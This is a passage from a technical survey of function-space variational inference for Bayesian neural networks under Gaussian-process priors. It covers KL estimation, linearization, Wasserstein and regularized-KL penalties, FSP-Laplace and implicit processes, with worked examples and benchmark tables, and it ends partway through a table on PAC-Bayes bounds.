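With a GP prior, nearby measurement points make the matrix K almost singular. Under an RBF kernel with τ = ℓ = 1, the values at two inputs 0.01 apart have a correlation of 0.99995, so K⁻¹ multiplies any difference between them by about 20,000. Sun and colleagues add Gaussian noise with variance γ² for stability, which changes K to K + γ²I. With γ² = 0.01, the factor falls to about 100.

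"Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks" compensates for underestimating the KL divergence by giving the KL term more weight. Dividing the exact objective by the number of training examples, N, gives this term a weight of 1/N, but the paper uses one over the batch size. In its largest experiment, with about 193,000 training examples and batches of 500, that is nearly 400 times the exact weight.

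This choice has a justification. If the measurement points include all the training inputs, Sun and colleagues prove that

expected log-likelihood − KL(Q_X‖P_X) = log p(D) − KL(Q_X‖posterior at X)

The objective is then still a lower bound on log p(D), even though its KL term may be an underestimate. With the larger weight, the same result holds for each batch treated as the whole dataset, but the network is then trained as if there were much less data than there is.

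To test extrapolation, Sun and colleagues drew 20 noisy observations of a sine wave from inputs between −2 and 2, leaving a gap in the middle. The measurement points were all 20 training inputs plus 40 random inputs between −5 and 5. With a prior that combined a periodic and an RBF kernel, the network's predictions were close to the exact GP's but slightly less uncertain. The ReLU network had no periodic structure, so the periodic extrapolation came from the prior. Bayes by Backprop fit the training data only after Sun and colleagues multiplied its KL term by 0.001, and it then extrapolated badly.

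### A benchmark with a known answer

Good predictions don't show that a method has approximated the posterior well, since a poor approximation can compensate for a poor model. Burt and colleagues therefore tested the estimates on Bayesian linear regression:

y = wᵀφ(x) + noise, with w ~ N(0, I)

Here φ(x) is a fixed vector of features. The posterior is Gaussian and has a closed form, and the divergence between functions equals the one between weights. This makes it possible to measure how far each method's Q lies from the true posterior. They compared four ways of computing the KL term during training:

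- the exact divergence
- the divergence at one random set of points, fixed throughout training
- the divergence at a new random set of points at every step
- new random points at every step, with gradients from the spectral Stein estimator

The second and third versions use the closed form for Gaussians at the chosen points, so the last comparison isolates the error of the Stein estimator. Burt and colleagues ran each version with independent Gaussians over the weights and with a full covariance matrix, which can represent the posterior exactly. They left out the extra weight on the KL term.

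Their first experiment had one input variable, 20 bump-shaped features and 40 observations in two clusters. They estimated the divergence from function values at ten points, half of them training inputs and half distributed uniformly over the range of the data. In the second, they fitted a sparse GP with 100 inducing points to each of several standard regression datasets and used it to define 100 features. They estimated the divergence at 80 points, split the same way, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

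All three approximations overfitted. Training with new random points generally brought Q closest to the true posterior, and training with the Stein estimator tended to do worse. On two datasets, Boston (house prices) and Concrete (concrete strength), the Q trained with the Stein estimator was much further from the posterior than the Q trained with the same sampling scheme and exact gradients.

Burt and colleagues explain why fixed measurement points fail by deriving the best mean for Q. The KL term penalizes the mean only in directions that change the function at the measurement points. In the first experiment, ten points constrain at most ten of the 20 directions in weight space. In the remaining directions, Q's mean is chosen only to fit the data.

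The variance suffers as well. Suppose a function has independent N(0, 1) values at two inputs, and we observe y = 1 at each with noise variance 0.25. The best Q depends on where training measures the divergence:

| Measurement points | Q for the first value | Q for the second value |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs | N(0.8, 0.2), exact | N(0.8, 0.2), exact |
| Always the first input | N(0.8, 0.2) | Mean 1, variance 0 |
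| One of the two, at random each step | N(0.89, 0.11) | N(0.89, 0.11) |

If the KL term is always evaluated at the same point, the second value has no penalty, and the likelihood alone drives its variance to zero. If the point is chosen at random each time, each value is penalized half the time, which has the same effect as halving the KL term. Doubling the term's weight would restore the exact answer here, but in a real network nobody knows the right factor, and it may differ from one part of the function to another.

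### Linearizing the network

Rudner and colleagues avoid the Stein estimator by making the function values Gaussian. Prior and posterior share one architecture, and both use the linearized network described earlier, expanded around the mean weights m. If the weights have distribution N(m, S), its values at the measurement points X are Gaussian with

mean f(X; m)

covariance J(X; m) S J(X; m)ᵀ

where the Jacobian J has one row per function value and one column per weight. The same formulas, with the prior's own mean and covariance, give the Gaussian for P. The KL divergence then follows from the closed form. The expansion enters only the KL term, while the likelihood and the final predictions use the original network.

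A network with two weights shows the whole calculation. Let f(x) = b + tanh(ux). Under P, both weights are N(0, 1). Under Q, b is N(0, 0.1) and u is N(1, 0.1). The derivative with respect to b is 1, and the derivative with respect to u is x(1 − tanh²(ux)). At the inputs 1 and 2, the Jacobians are

J_P = [ 1 1 ]
[ 1 2 ]

J_Q = [ 1 0.420 ]
[ 1 0.141 ]

The Gaussian for P has mean (0, 0), variances 2 and 5, and covariance 3. The Gaussian for Q has mean (0.76, 0.96), variances 0.118 and 0.102, and covariance 0.106. The closed form gives

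KL = ½ [ 0.157 + 0.354 − 2 + 7.161 ] = 2.84

The true divergence at the two inputs is smaller than the linearized estimate, because it cannot exceed the divergence over all inputs. Each function comes from exactly one pair of weights, so the divergence over all inputs equals the divergence between the weights, which is 1.90. A linearized estimate can therefore be too high or too low, and the supremum theorem no longer determines which.

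#### What the expansion loses

The error comes from the curvature of the network. Under the linearized prior, the function is the straight line b + ux, whose standard deviation is 2.2 at x = 2 and 10 at x = 10. The real function levels off, and its standard deviation stays below 1.42 everywhere. Under Q, the tanh term at x = 2 has a standard deviation of 0.045 after linearization but about 0.10 in the real network. The penalty therefore pulls the linearized Q towards the linearized prior, and both differ from the real network's distributions.

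Rudner and colleagues note that the linear approximation improves as the variances of Q and P shrink, but they choose a prior that is very uncertain away from the data. A zero-mean prior can cause a worse problem. In a standard tanh network with trainable output weights, setting all parameters to zero makes the gradient of the output zero with respect to every parameter except the output bias, so the linearized prior produces only constant functions.

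Adding a third measurement point makes the divergence in the example infinite, as in the earlier one-weight case. Cinquin and Bamler point out that Rudner and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonals of the covariance matrices to keep the calculation stable.

#### What the Jacobian costs

For a network with 10 million weights, ten outputs and 50 measurement points, J has 500 rows and 5 billion entries, which take up 20 gigabytes at four bytes each. Computing J S Jᵀ takes about 2.5 × 10¹² multiplications, and training has to repeat this at every step.

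Rudner and colleagues therefore treat the final layer separately. They draw one sample of the weights in all earlier layers and add its linearized effect to the mean. Only the final layer's weights contribute to the covariance. With 512 features and ten outputs, that layer has 5,130 weights including biases, so its part of the Jacobian is about 2,000 times smaller than the full Jacobian. The resulting distribution is still Gaussian, but it leaves out the variance from the earlier layers. In the two-weight network, treating b as the final layer would reduce the prior's variance at x = 2 from 5 to 1.

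They also handle the supremum differently. At each step, they draw several sets of measurement points, which they call context points, and use the largest divergence across the sets. This maximum is closer to the theorem's supremum than an average would be, although they describe it as a crude approximation.

They report lower errors than Sun and colleagues on five of six standard regression datasets, though one of those differences was negligible (0.409 against 0.412). On the sixth, Boston, their error was much higher (3.63 against 2.38). This is weak evidence about which estimator is better, because they report the best hyperparameters for their own method and the two methods used different priors.

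### Choosing the measurement points

The penalty acts directly only at the measurement points. Elsewhere, the prior influences the network only through how the network generalizes from those points. Choosing these points therefore partly determines where the prior applies, and Rudner and colleagues call it a problem-specific modelling choice.

Training inputs are the easiest to obtain. They keep the estimate sensitive to where the posterior has moved away from the prior, but they don't constrain the network elsewhere. Sun et al. and Rudner et al. therefore both add other points.

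For tabular data, Sun and colleagues sample uniformly from a box that extends beyond the training data by half its range on each side, making it twice as wide as the data in every coordinate. With one input variable, half the points fall within the range of the data. With ten, only one in 1,024 is within range in every coordinate. Rudner and colleagues use the range of the data itself, which solves this problem but gives no points for extrapolation beyond it. Neither method accounts for correlations between input variables, so many points may combine values that never occur together, such as a very small house with nine bedrooms.

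Uniform sampling is worse for images. If each of the 784 pixels in a small greyscale image is independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the image's average brightness has a standard deviation of 0.01. Nearly all such images look like the same mid-grey static, so they constrain the network only in one small region that contains no photographs. Rudner and colleagues instead use single-colour images, which vary in brightness but contain no shapes. They take the value for each channel from a random pixel in the training data.

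The alternative is to borrow related images from another dataset. Rudner and colleagues tested whether a network's uncertainty separated familiar from unfamiliar images. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability (in percent) that the network is more uncertain about a random unfamiliar image than about a random familiar one. For FashionMNIST, the related images were cursive Japanese characters (KMNIST). For CIFAR-10, they came from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

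| Training data and unfamiliar data | Single trained network | Single-colour points | Points from a related dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, handwritten digits | 87.0 | 96.2 | 99.8 |
| FashionMNIST, letters (NotMNIST) | 74.9 | 95.0 | 97.3 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers (SVHN) | 94.7 | 94.8 | 98.1 |

On CIFAR-10, single-colour points gave no improvement over the ordinary network. The whole gain came from using CIFAR-100 images, which the competing methods did not have. On FashionMNIST, the borrowed characters look more like digits and letters than clothing, so good test results partly reflect a good guess about which unfamiliar images will appear.

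Cinquin and Bamler trained on FashionMNIST with their own method, which keeps the linearized network but changes the divergence. Replacing uniform random points with images from another dataset, KMNIST, raised the accuracy of detecting unfamiliar images from 85.3% to 99.7%, but roughly doubled the calibration error on familiar images, from 0.020 to 0.042. When they made the same change in the method of Rudner and colleagues, detection accuracy fell slightly, from 80.2% to 77.9%, so the benefit also depends on the rest of the method.

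#### How many points are enough

Cinquin and Bamler report that rough priors need more measurement points than smooth ones, as does *FSP-Laplace* (2024), which fits a Gaussian around a trained network under a GP prior. Under a rough prior, the function's values at the measurement points determine less of its variance between them. For example, if two points are one length scale apart, the values there determine 97% of the function's variance at the midpoint under an RBF kernel, but 54% under the rougher Matérn-1/2 kernel.

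Even for a smooth prior, covering the input space quickly becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows. If each dimension spans four length scales, a grid with points one length scale apart needs five points in one dimension and 9.8 million in ten. Drawing new points at every training step covers more of the space over time, but almost all of a high-dimensional space remains uncovered.

*laplax* (2025), a software library for Gaussian approximations around trained networks, recommends using a small set of new points at each training step, because each step has to solve a linear system whose size grows with the number of points. The final posterior approximation is computed only once and needs a large set that covers the region where the user will make predictions.

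### What later methods kept

The methods from 2019 to 2022 now serve mainly as a starting point for other methods. Of their components, random measurement points have lasted best. Cinquin and Bamler kept these points and the linearized network but dropped the Stein estimator, which they consider hard to use in practice. They didn't need it because the function values were Gaussian under both distributions in the divergence.

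*Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) keeps the usual KL term on the weights and adds a penalty based on the GP's log density at the measurement points, instead of estimating a divergence between functions. The penalty in effect changes the weight prior to favour functions typical of the GP. It is finite for any network and needs no estimate of q.

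*Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes* (Ortega, Masegosa and Nielsen, 2026) avoids both linearization and estimates at measurement points. It draws a function from the prior, replaces its values at M inducing inputs with new ones, and adjusts the values at all other inputs using covariances estimated from prior samples. Q and the prior share this construction and differ only in the distribution of the M coefficients that determine the new values, so the KL term is an ordinary divergence between two M-dimensional Gaussians. For a GP prior, the method reduces to a sparse GP.

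For other priors, the construction changes the prior. With enough samples, the modified prior has the same mean and covariance as the original, but its other properties can differ. For example, if the original prior produces piecewise constant functions, adding a smooth correction means they are no longer piecewise constant. The user still has to choose the inducing inputs.

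## Changing the objective when the divergence is infinite

When KL(Q‖P) is infinite, the expected log-likelihood in the ELBO is usually still finite. Generalized variational inference keeps this term and replaces the KL divergence with a penalty that stays finite.

The approach treats Bayes' rule as an optimization problem. Of all distributions Q over functions, the exact posterior is the one that minimizes

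KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[log p(D | f)]

For weights, this follows from the identity behind the ELBO, and Wild and colleagues prove it for infinite-dimensional function spaces. In 2019 Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas proposed the more general objective

D(Q, P) − E_Q[log p(D | f)]

where D is any measure of dissimilarity that is never negative and is zero only if Q and P agree. Wild and colleagues extended this proposal from densities to distributions over functions.

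With a GP prior and noisy data, the exact posterior has a finite divergence from the prior, so the original objective has a finite minimum over all Q. The objective becomes infinite only when Q has to come from a network. The alternative to a new penalty is therefore to change the prior and the permitted Q so that the ordinary KL divergence is finite, as variational implicit processes do.

### The Wasserstein distance between Gaussian measures

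Wild and colleagues use the 2-Wasserstein distance as the penalty. They treat P and Q as Gaussian measures, meaning Gaussian distributions on a space of functions with a finite average square. A GP qualifies if its mean belongs to that space and its variance has a finite average over the inputs. With means m and covariance operators C, the distance has a closed form:

W² = ‖m_P − m_Q‖² + tr C_P + tr C_Q − 2 tr[(C_P^½ C_Q C_P^½)^½]

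Suppose P and Q split into the same independent components, with variances λₖ under P and qₖ under Q. The covariance part is then the sum of (√λₖ − √qₖ)². For example, let λₖ = 1/k², and let Q vary only along the first component, with variance 1. The KL divergence is infinite, but W² is 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 0.645.

The method estimates the first three terms by averaging over the training inputs. It estimates the last term from the eigenvalues of a matrix built on a random subset of about 100 training inputs. The mean of Q is an ordinary neural network without a distribution over its weights, and the covariance of Q is that of a sparse GP.

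One drawback is that the penalty constrains the mean only at the training inputs. Cinquin and Bamler give an example with a periodic prior where the covariance of Q was periodic but its mean was not.

The Wasserstein distance also leads to different posteriors from Bayes' rule, even when Q is unrestricted. Take a single function value with prior N(0, 1) and one observation y = 1 with noise variance 0.25. The exact posterior is N(0.8, 0.2). With W² as the penalty (the stated objective adds W, but the mini-batch version adds W²), the objective for Q = N(m, s²) is, up to a constant,

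2(1 − m)² + 2s² + m² + (1 − s)²

and the best Q is N(0.67, 0.11). After 100 such observations, the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.05, while this Q has one of 0.005. The KL divergence contains the term −log s, which grows without limit as Q narrows, whereas W² charges only 1 for having no variance. The sparse GP covariance limits this collapse, because its variance cannot fall below what the inducing points leave undetermined.

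The result also depends on the units of the outputs. If the modeller records them in decimetres instead of metres, W² is 100 times larger but the data term is unchanged, up to a constant. Converted back to metres, the best Q after one observation is then N(0.02, 0.96), which the data barely affect. Changing units does not affect the KL divergence. Standardizing the outputs removes the ambiguity, but the weight of the penalty is still a convention.

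In tests by Wild and colleagues, the method had the best average rank of the eight methods ranked on nine regression datasets, and the lowest negative log-likelihood on four of them. It reached 83.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 77.4% for a single trained network, although the competing figures came from earlier papers, so the training set-ups may differ. But its uncertainty separated CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers poorly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.618, compared with 0.809 for the single network.

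Cinquin and Bamler later ran the method on eleven regression datasets, and it had a lower log-likelihood than their own method on ten. On one of these, Kin8nm, the two methods had the same squared error, so the difference came from their uncertainty estimates.

### The regularized KL divergence

Cinquin and Bamler stay closer to the KL divergence. They use a version due to Minh Ha Quang, which adds γ times the identity to both covariance operators:

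D^γ(Q‖P) = ½⟨m_Q − m_P, (C_P + γI)⁻¹(m_Q − m_P)⟩ + ½ Tr[(C_P + γI)⁻¹(C_Q + γI) − I] − ½ log det[(C_P + γI)⁻¹(C_Q + γI)]

Here Tr and det are extensions of the trace and determinant to infinite dimensions. The formula is the usual Gaussian one with every variance increased by γ, so no variance is zero. D^γ is finite for any two Gaussian measures and any γ > 0. If the ordinary KL divergence is finite, D^γ approaches it as γ goes to zero. D^γ never exceeds the KL divergence, because adding the same noise to both distributions cannot increase the divergence.

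The prior can be any GP that defines a Gaussian measure. Q is a network with Gaussian weights, linearized around their mean. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the expected log-likelihood on a batch of data and scale it up to the whole dataset.
2. Draw M measurement points.
3. Compute the means and covariance matrices of Q and P at those points, add γM to every diagonal entry of both matrices, and apply the ordinary Gaussian formula for KL(Q‖P).
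4. Subtract the result from the expected log-likelihood, and update the mean and covariance of the weights.

Unlike Rudner and colleagues, Cinquin and Bamler also use the linearized network in the likelihood, which made training more stable. The factor M in the third step is needed because the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix grow roughly in proportion to the number of points. Sun and colleagues instead added a fixed amount of noise, which shrinks relative to the eigenvalues as the number of points increases, so the estimate keeps growing.

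With high probability, the estimation error is at most a constant times 1/√M. The constant depends on γ and is enormous for the value Cinquin and Bamler recommend. For 500 points, γ = 10⁻¹⁰, means of zero and variances of at most 1, the theorem guarantees with 95% probability only that the error is below about 10²⁹ nats. They note that the bound may be far too pessimistic. In their experiments, the estimate settled quickly, except for very rough priors with very small γ.

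#### What γ changes

The size of the regularized divergence is partly the user's choice. Take the same example as before, with prior variances 1/k² and a Q that matches the prior along the first component and has no variance along the others. The means are equal. The first component then contributes nothing, and each of the others contributes

½ [ log(1 + λₖ/γ) − λₖ/(λₖ + γ) ]

Replacing the sum with an integral gives π/(4√γ). The table compares this approximation with the sum itself.

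| γ | Regularized KL, in nats | π/(4√γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.785 |
| 0.01 | 4.2 | 7.9 |
| 0.0001 | 71.5 | 78.5 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 775 | 785 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 78,522 | 78,540 |

The divergence grows as γ shrinks because more components have a prior variance above γ. There are about 1/√γ such components, and for small γ they account for 94% of the divergence. A smoother prior has fewer of them. If its variances are 1, e⁻¹, e⁻² and so on, the divergence at γ = 10⁻¹⁰ is only 116 nats.

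Only the part of the penalty that changes with Q affects training, so a large total does not by itself mean a strong penalty. If Q could also match the prior along the second component, the penalty would fall by 10.3 nats at γ = 10⁻¹⁰, but by only 1.1 nats at γ = 0.01. A small γ therefore favors spreading the network's uncertainty over many components more strongly. It also increases the penalty for shifting the mean away from the prior's. Along the hundredth component, where the prior variance is 0.0001, a shift of 0.1 in the mean adds 50 nats when γ is tiny and 0.5 nats when γ = 0.01.

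The single function value shows the effect on Q directly, again with y = 1 and noise variance 0.25:

| γ | Mean of Q | Variance of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.800 | 0.200 (exact posterior) |
| 0.01 | 0.802 | 0.190 |
| 0.1 | 0.815 | 0.104 |
| 0.25 | 0.833 | 0 |

At γ = 0.25, Q loses all its uncertainty, because γ alone keeps the logarithm finite. Cinquin and Bamler likewise found that increasing γ reduces the prior's influence. They recommend making γ just large enough to prevent numerical errors and using as many measurement points as the available compute allows. In most experiments, they fixed γ at 10⁻¹⁰.

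#### The 2025 tests

Cinquin and Bamler compared six methods for Bayesian networks on eleven regression datasets, using five-fold cross-validation and 500 measurement points. The table shows the average test log-likelihood for four of them, where higher is better.

| Dataset | Examples | Regularized KL | Sun and colleagues | Rudner and colleagues | Bayes by Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 308 | 1.06 | 0.55 | −1.19 | −1.64 |
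| Boston | 506 | −0.73 | −0.57 | −1.42 | −1.31 |
| Energy | 768 | 1.32 | 1.38 | 0.80 | −0.93 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | −0.46 | −0.39 | −0.98 | −1.35 |
| Wine | 1,599 | −1.29 | −1.22 | −2.14 | −1.25 |
| Kin8nm | 8,192 | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.64 |
| Power | 9,568 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.00 |
| Naval | 11,934 | 3.64 | 2.17 | 2.76 | 1.03 |
| Protein | 45,730 | −1.04 | −1.05 | −1.01 | −1.11 |
| Wave | 288,000 | 5.52 | 6.61 | 5.15 | 6.88 |
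| Denmark | 434,874 | −0.49 | −0.80 | −0.51 | −0.68 |
| Mean rank | | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 |

The other two methods, a variational implicit process and a linearized Laplace approximation, had mean ranks of 2.1 and 2.5. The regularized KL divergence also had the best mean rank for squared error, at 1.4.

The regularized KL method has a small lead over the method of Sun and colleagues. Its average is higher on six datasets and lower on five, and methods with overlapping error bars share a rank. Its advantage over the method of Rudner and colleagues is clearer, with a higher average on ten of the eleven datasets. This second comparison is more informative about the prior, because both methods linearize the network but only the regularized KL divergence allows a GP prior. On the Wave dataset, however, Bayes by Backprop did best with an ordinary weight prior.

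In a test on ocean currents, each method reconstructed the flow in the Gulf of Mexico from 20 velocity measurements by drifting buoys. Both the GP prior and the networks included a standard decomposition of a flow into a gradient part and a rotating part. The regularized KL divergence gave a squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.034 for the method of Rudner and colleagues and 0.026 for the implicit process. A plain GP had a lower error (0.013) and a much better log-likelihood (−0.5 against −6.6). Cinquin and Bamler conclude that the network's own assumptions did harm because the kernel already described the physics well.

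For images, the measurement points mattered more than the divergence. In the FashionMNIST test described earlier, switching from partly random points to KMNIST raised the accuracy of detecting unfamiliar images from 0.853 to 0.997. When the network was trained on handwritten digits and had to detect clothing, the same switch raised accuracy from 0.921 to 0.980. In both cases, the KMNIST points slightly worsened the log-likelihood on familiar images, so a user who cares mainly about those images might prefer the partly random points.

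The network's architecture also limits which priors it can follow. In tests on a simple curve, small ReLU networks underfitted under a smooth prior and lost their uncertainty under a rough one. Small tanh networks worked with most standard kernels.

### Penalizing one function

*FSP-Laplace* avoids a divergence between distributions altogether. It trains a single network under a GP prior with mean μ, and adds uncertainty afterwards. Training minimizes

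−log p(D | f) + ½‖f − μ‖²

The norm is taken in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, whose functions are smoother than typical draws from the GP. If cₙ are the coefficients of f − μ along the kernel's Mercer eigenfunctions, the squared norm is the sum of cₙ²/λₙ. The Mercer prior described earlier uses the same penalty.

This resembles finding the most probable function, but function space has no density to maximize. *FSP-Laplace* therefore uses a weak mode, a function f* for which a small ball around f* has at least as much probability as a ball of the same radius around any other function, in the limit as the radius shrinks. Under suitable conditions, minimizing the objective over all functions in the Hilbert space gives a weak mode of the GP posterior. *FSP-Laplace* conjectures that this also holds when the minimization is restricted to functions the network can represent, but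 proves only a weaker result in which this restriction is reached as a limit.

At a set of points C where the kernel matrix is K, the estimate of the squared norm is

(f(C) − μ(C))ᵀ K⁻¹ (f(C) − μ(C))

An estimate of the squared norm from a finite set of points can never be too high. For example, under a Matérn-1/2 kernel with length scale 1, the function sin(2πx) on the interval from 0 to 1 has a squared norm of 10.1. Measuring the function at 0, ½ and 1 gives an estimate of zero, since it is zero at all three points. Five equally spaced points give 8.2 and nine give 9.6. Drawing new points at every training step prevents the network from learning oscillations that are missed because they always fall between the measured points.

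#### Adding the uncertainty

The second stage is a Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred at the trained weights whose covariance is the inverse of the objective's second-derivative matrix there. Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, describe it as an efficient way to turn an ordinary trained network into a Bayesian one, and their library includes the version with GP priors. For the single function value, the second derivative is 5, with 1 from the prior and 4 from the observation, so the approximation is N(0.8, 0.2), which is the exact posterior.

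For a real network, exp(−objective) often has an infinite integral over the weights, for the same reason as with the Mercer prior. *FSP-Laplace* linearizes the network around the trained weights, which makes the penalty quadratic, and sets the variance to zero in directions that the penalty doesn't constrain. In effect, this projects the GP prior onto the functions that small changes in the weights can produce and discards any uncertainty the GP had in other directions.

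The calculation never stores the full matrices, which would be too large for a big network. Rounding errors can make directions with tiny eigenvalues appear to have a huge variance, so the algorithm removes the smallest eigenvalues until the posterior variance at the measurement points is no larger than the prior variance.

#### Results

One test of the method used monthly CO₂ measurements from Mauna Loa between 1974 and 2024, with a kernel designed for this series. The method's squared error was 8.9, compared with 28.3 for an ordinary Laplace approximation and 35.7 for a GP with the same kernel. Both networks had the same periodic input features, so the features alone do not explain the improvement over the ordinary Laplace approximation. Sun and colleagues' method used the same kernel and features but had an error of 38.4, so the inference method also mattered. All the networks underestimated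 the noise, and the GP had the best log-likelihood.

On the ocean currents, *FSP-Laplace* reports a squared error of 0.017, between those of the plain GP and the regularized KL divergence. Its log-likelihood of 0.28 is better than the GP's −0.51.

The uncertainty on images again depended on the measurement points. Accuracy in separating FashionMNIST clothing from digits was 0.994 with KMNIST points but 0.797 with random points, almost the same as the 0.794 of a single network without a GP prior.

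#### A penalty averaged over Q

*Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* adds a similar penalty to ordinary variational inference over weights. Its network computes how fast a ship's position, speed and course are changing, and a numerical solver turns these rates into a trajectory. The GP prior applies to the rates because the distribution of the trajectories has no closed form. This is a weaker condition than a prior on the trajectories, since networks whose rates agree with the GP at the measurement points can still produce different trajectories.

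If the rates at the measurement points have mean m and covariance Σ under Q, the average penalty for each output is, apart from a constant,

½ mᵀK⁻¹m + ½ tr(K⁻¹Σ)

Both terms also appear in the Gaussian formula for KL(Q‖P). The method omits that formula's −½ log det Σ term, which becomes infinite when Q varies in too few directions. By itself, this omission would let Q lose all its variance, so the method keeps the KL divergence on the weights.

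The two priors then act together. Suppose the only weight is the function value, and both priors are N(0, 1). With a penalty coefficient of 1, their product is an N(0, 0.5) prior, and the observation y = 1 gives a posterior of N(0.67, 0.17) instead of the N(0.8, 0.2) that the weight prior alone would give. The paper chooses the coefficient that performs best on validation data. It uses 20 to 50 fixed measurement points, taken from clusters of observed ship states or mainly from turns and decelerations. On a week of data from New York harbour, it reports better accuracy and calibration than with the weight prior alone.

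Representing Q by a finite collection of networks also avoids the need for its density. Agata and Okazaki (2026), in *Functional-prior-based approaches to Bayesian PDE-constrained inversion using physics-informed neural networks*, do this for seismic and groundwater problems by applying Bayes' rule to the networks' values at chosen points. They also tried first fitting a prior over the weights to the GP. They found that both approaches estimated the posterior accurately, but that the collection of networks was more accurate and the fitted prior was more flexible, since it works with existing methods for sampling weights.

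### Variational implicit processes

An implicit process is a prior that one can sample but whose density is unknown, such as a simulator or a network with random weights. Ma, Li and Hernández-Lobato introduced variational implicit processes for such priors in 2019. They keep the KL divergence but replace the prior. The method draws S functions g₁, …, g_S from the original prior, with average ḡ, and considers only functions of the form

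f(x) = ḡ(x) + (1/√S) Σₛ aₛ (gₛ(x) − ḡ(x))

The coefficients aₛ are independent N(0, 1) variables under the new prior and have another Gaussian distribution under Q. The penalty is the KL divergence between these two S-dimensional Gaussians, which is finite as long as Q's covariance has full rank.

However, Q can only mix the S functions. With 20 functions, 20 precise observations generally determine the whole function, including its values in regions without data. The uncertainty in those regions disappears, although it would have remained under the original prior.

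Sparse implicit processes, a later version from 2022, use inducing points and train a second network to estimate the divergence. A 2026 version passes the coefficients through a normalizing flow, so their distribution need not be Gaussian, but it still mixes the same S functions.

The October 2026 method of Ortega and colleagues, described earlier, instead starts each sample from a new function g drawn from the prior and corrects it to take new values u at the inducing points Z:

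f(x) = g(x) + K̂(x, Z) K̂(Z, Z)⁻¹ [u − g(Z)]

Here K̂ is a covariance estimated from prior samples, and u is a linear function of M Gaussian coefficients a. The prior and posterior differ only in the distribution of a, so all other factors cancel in the density ratio and the KL divergence is finite. The uncertainty in g remains wherever the inducing points provide little information.

This construction can modify a prior that isn't a GP. Ortega and colleagues show this with a simulator of the predator–prey equations. Each method received noisy observations up to time 15 and forecast the populations from time 20 to 30. The last column shows how much the sampled curves violate the equations.

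| Distribution | Forecast error | Coverage of 90% intervals | Violation of the equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator prior, before seeing data | 0.63 | 90% | About 0.000001 |
| Modified prior, before seeing data | 0.63 | 93% | 0.31 |
| Mixture of 20 functions, 2019 method | 0.50 | 72% | 0.65 |
| Mixture of 20 functions with a flow | 0.57 | 82% | 0.62 |
| October 2026 method | 0.32 | 90% | 0.31 |

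The new method forecast best and had the right coverage, but its curves no longer satisfy the equations that define the simulator. This would matter to a scientist who chose the simulator because its equations must hold.

On electricity demand, 90% intervals from the 2019 method contained 26% of the true values, compared with 87% for the new method. Simple Gaussian conditioning on the same historical data had a slightly lower error than the new method (48.4 against 49.1) but a worse log-likelihood. In nine smaller regression tests, the new method often had the best or second-best score, but there it also tuned the prior on the training data. The method of Sun and colleagues had the lowest error on a dataset of song release years, at 8.91 compared with 8.98.

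### What is still Bayesian without the KL divergence

Wild and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, that a "true Bayesian" is committed to the KL divergence. Maximizing the ELBO brings Q closer to the exact posterior, which depends only on the prior, the likelihood and the data. Replacing the KL divergence with another penalty changes this target. In the Wasserstein example, N(0.67, 0.11) is the optimum over all distributions, so its difference from the exact posterior is not caused by a restricted Q.

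The new optimum can also depend on whether the data are used together or one observation at a time. Suppose there are two observations of the same function value, both equal to 1. Bayes' rule gives N(0.89, 0.11) either way. With the squared Wasserstein penalty, using them together gives N(0.80, 0.04), while updating on one after the other gives N(0.89, 0.01), so a user would need a reason to prefer one of these answers.

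The objective may also stop being a lower bound on log p(D). With the regularized KL divergence and γ = 0.25, its best value in the one-observation example is −0.96, which is higher than log p(D) = −1.43. The difference is negligible at γ = 10⁻¹⁰ in this example. But in general, one can't use the value of such an objective to compare two priors, as one might with the ELBO.

Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas reply that the usual justification for Bayes' rule assumes a correct prior, a correct likelihood and unlimited computing power. Since these assumptions often fail, they argue from axioms for the more general optimization problem, in which the KL divergence is one possible penalty. On this view, the prior is a reference point that Q should stay near, and the penalty defines how nearness is measured.

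This reply is convincing when the prior is a GP and Q is a network, because the usual objective is then infinite for every candidate and something has to change. It is much less helpful for choosing a new objective, because the axioms don't determine whether to use the Wasserstein distance or the regularized KL divergence, or what value γ should take. Methods that use implicit process priors avoid this objection by keeping the KL divergence, but a strict Bayesian could object that they change the prior for convenience.

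A more practical defence is to show that Q still ends up close to the ordinary posterior. Cinquin and Bamler tested this on five regression datasets small enough to compute the exact GP posterior. On Wine, the average Wasserstein distance from the exact posterior was 0.057 for their method and 0.122 for Sun and colleagues' method. On Energy, the two were nearly equal. A sparse GP, which has a finite KL divergence from the same prior, had a distance of 0.017 on Wine and was the closest of the three on most datasets. For data of this size, someone who mainly wants the GP posterior has little reason to use a network.

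## Using the divergence in a generalization bound

A PAC-Bayes bound limits a trained network's error on unseen data without using a test set. The classic version is due to David McAllester, and Beck and Ochs (2026), in *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning*, state it for distributions over functions. Let n be the number of training examples and δ a small probability of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training data, every Q satisfies

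true error ≤ training error + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ) + log n + 2) / (2n − 1) ]

Both errors are averages over functions drawn from Q.

The training examples must be drawn independently from the same distribution as the new data. The loss must lie between 0 and 1. A classifier's error rate meets this condition, but the negative log-likelihood in the ELBO doesn't, because it has no upper limit. P must not depend on the training data, but Q can depend on it in any way, because the inequality holds for all Q at once.

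The bound limits the average error of single functions drawn from Q, but a Bayesian network usually combines many draws. If it takes a majority vote, the vote's error is at most twice that average, because the vote is wrong only where at least half of the draws are wrong.

For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root takes these values:

| KL(Q‖P), in nats | Added to the training error |
|---|---|
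| 0 | 0.013 |
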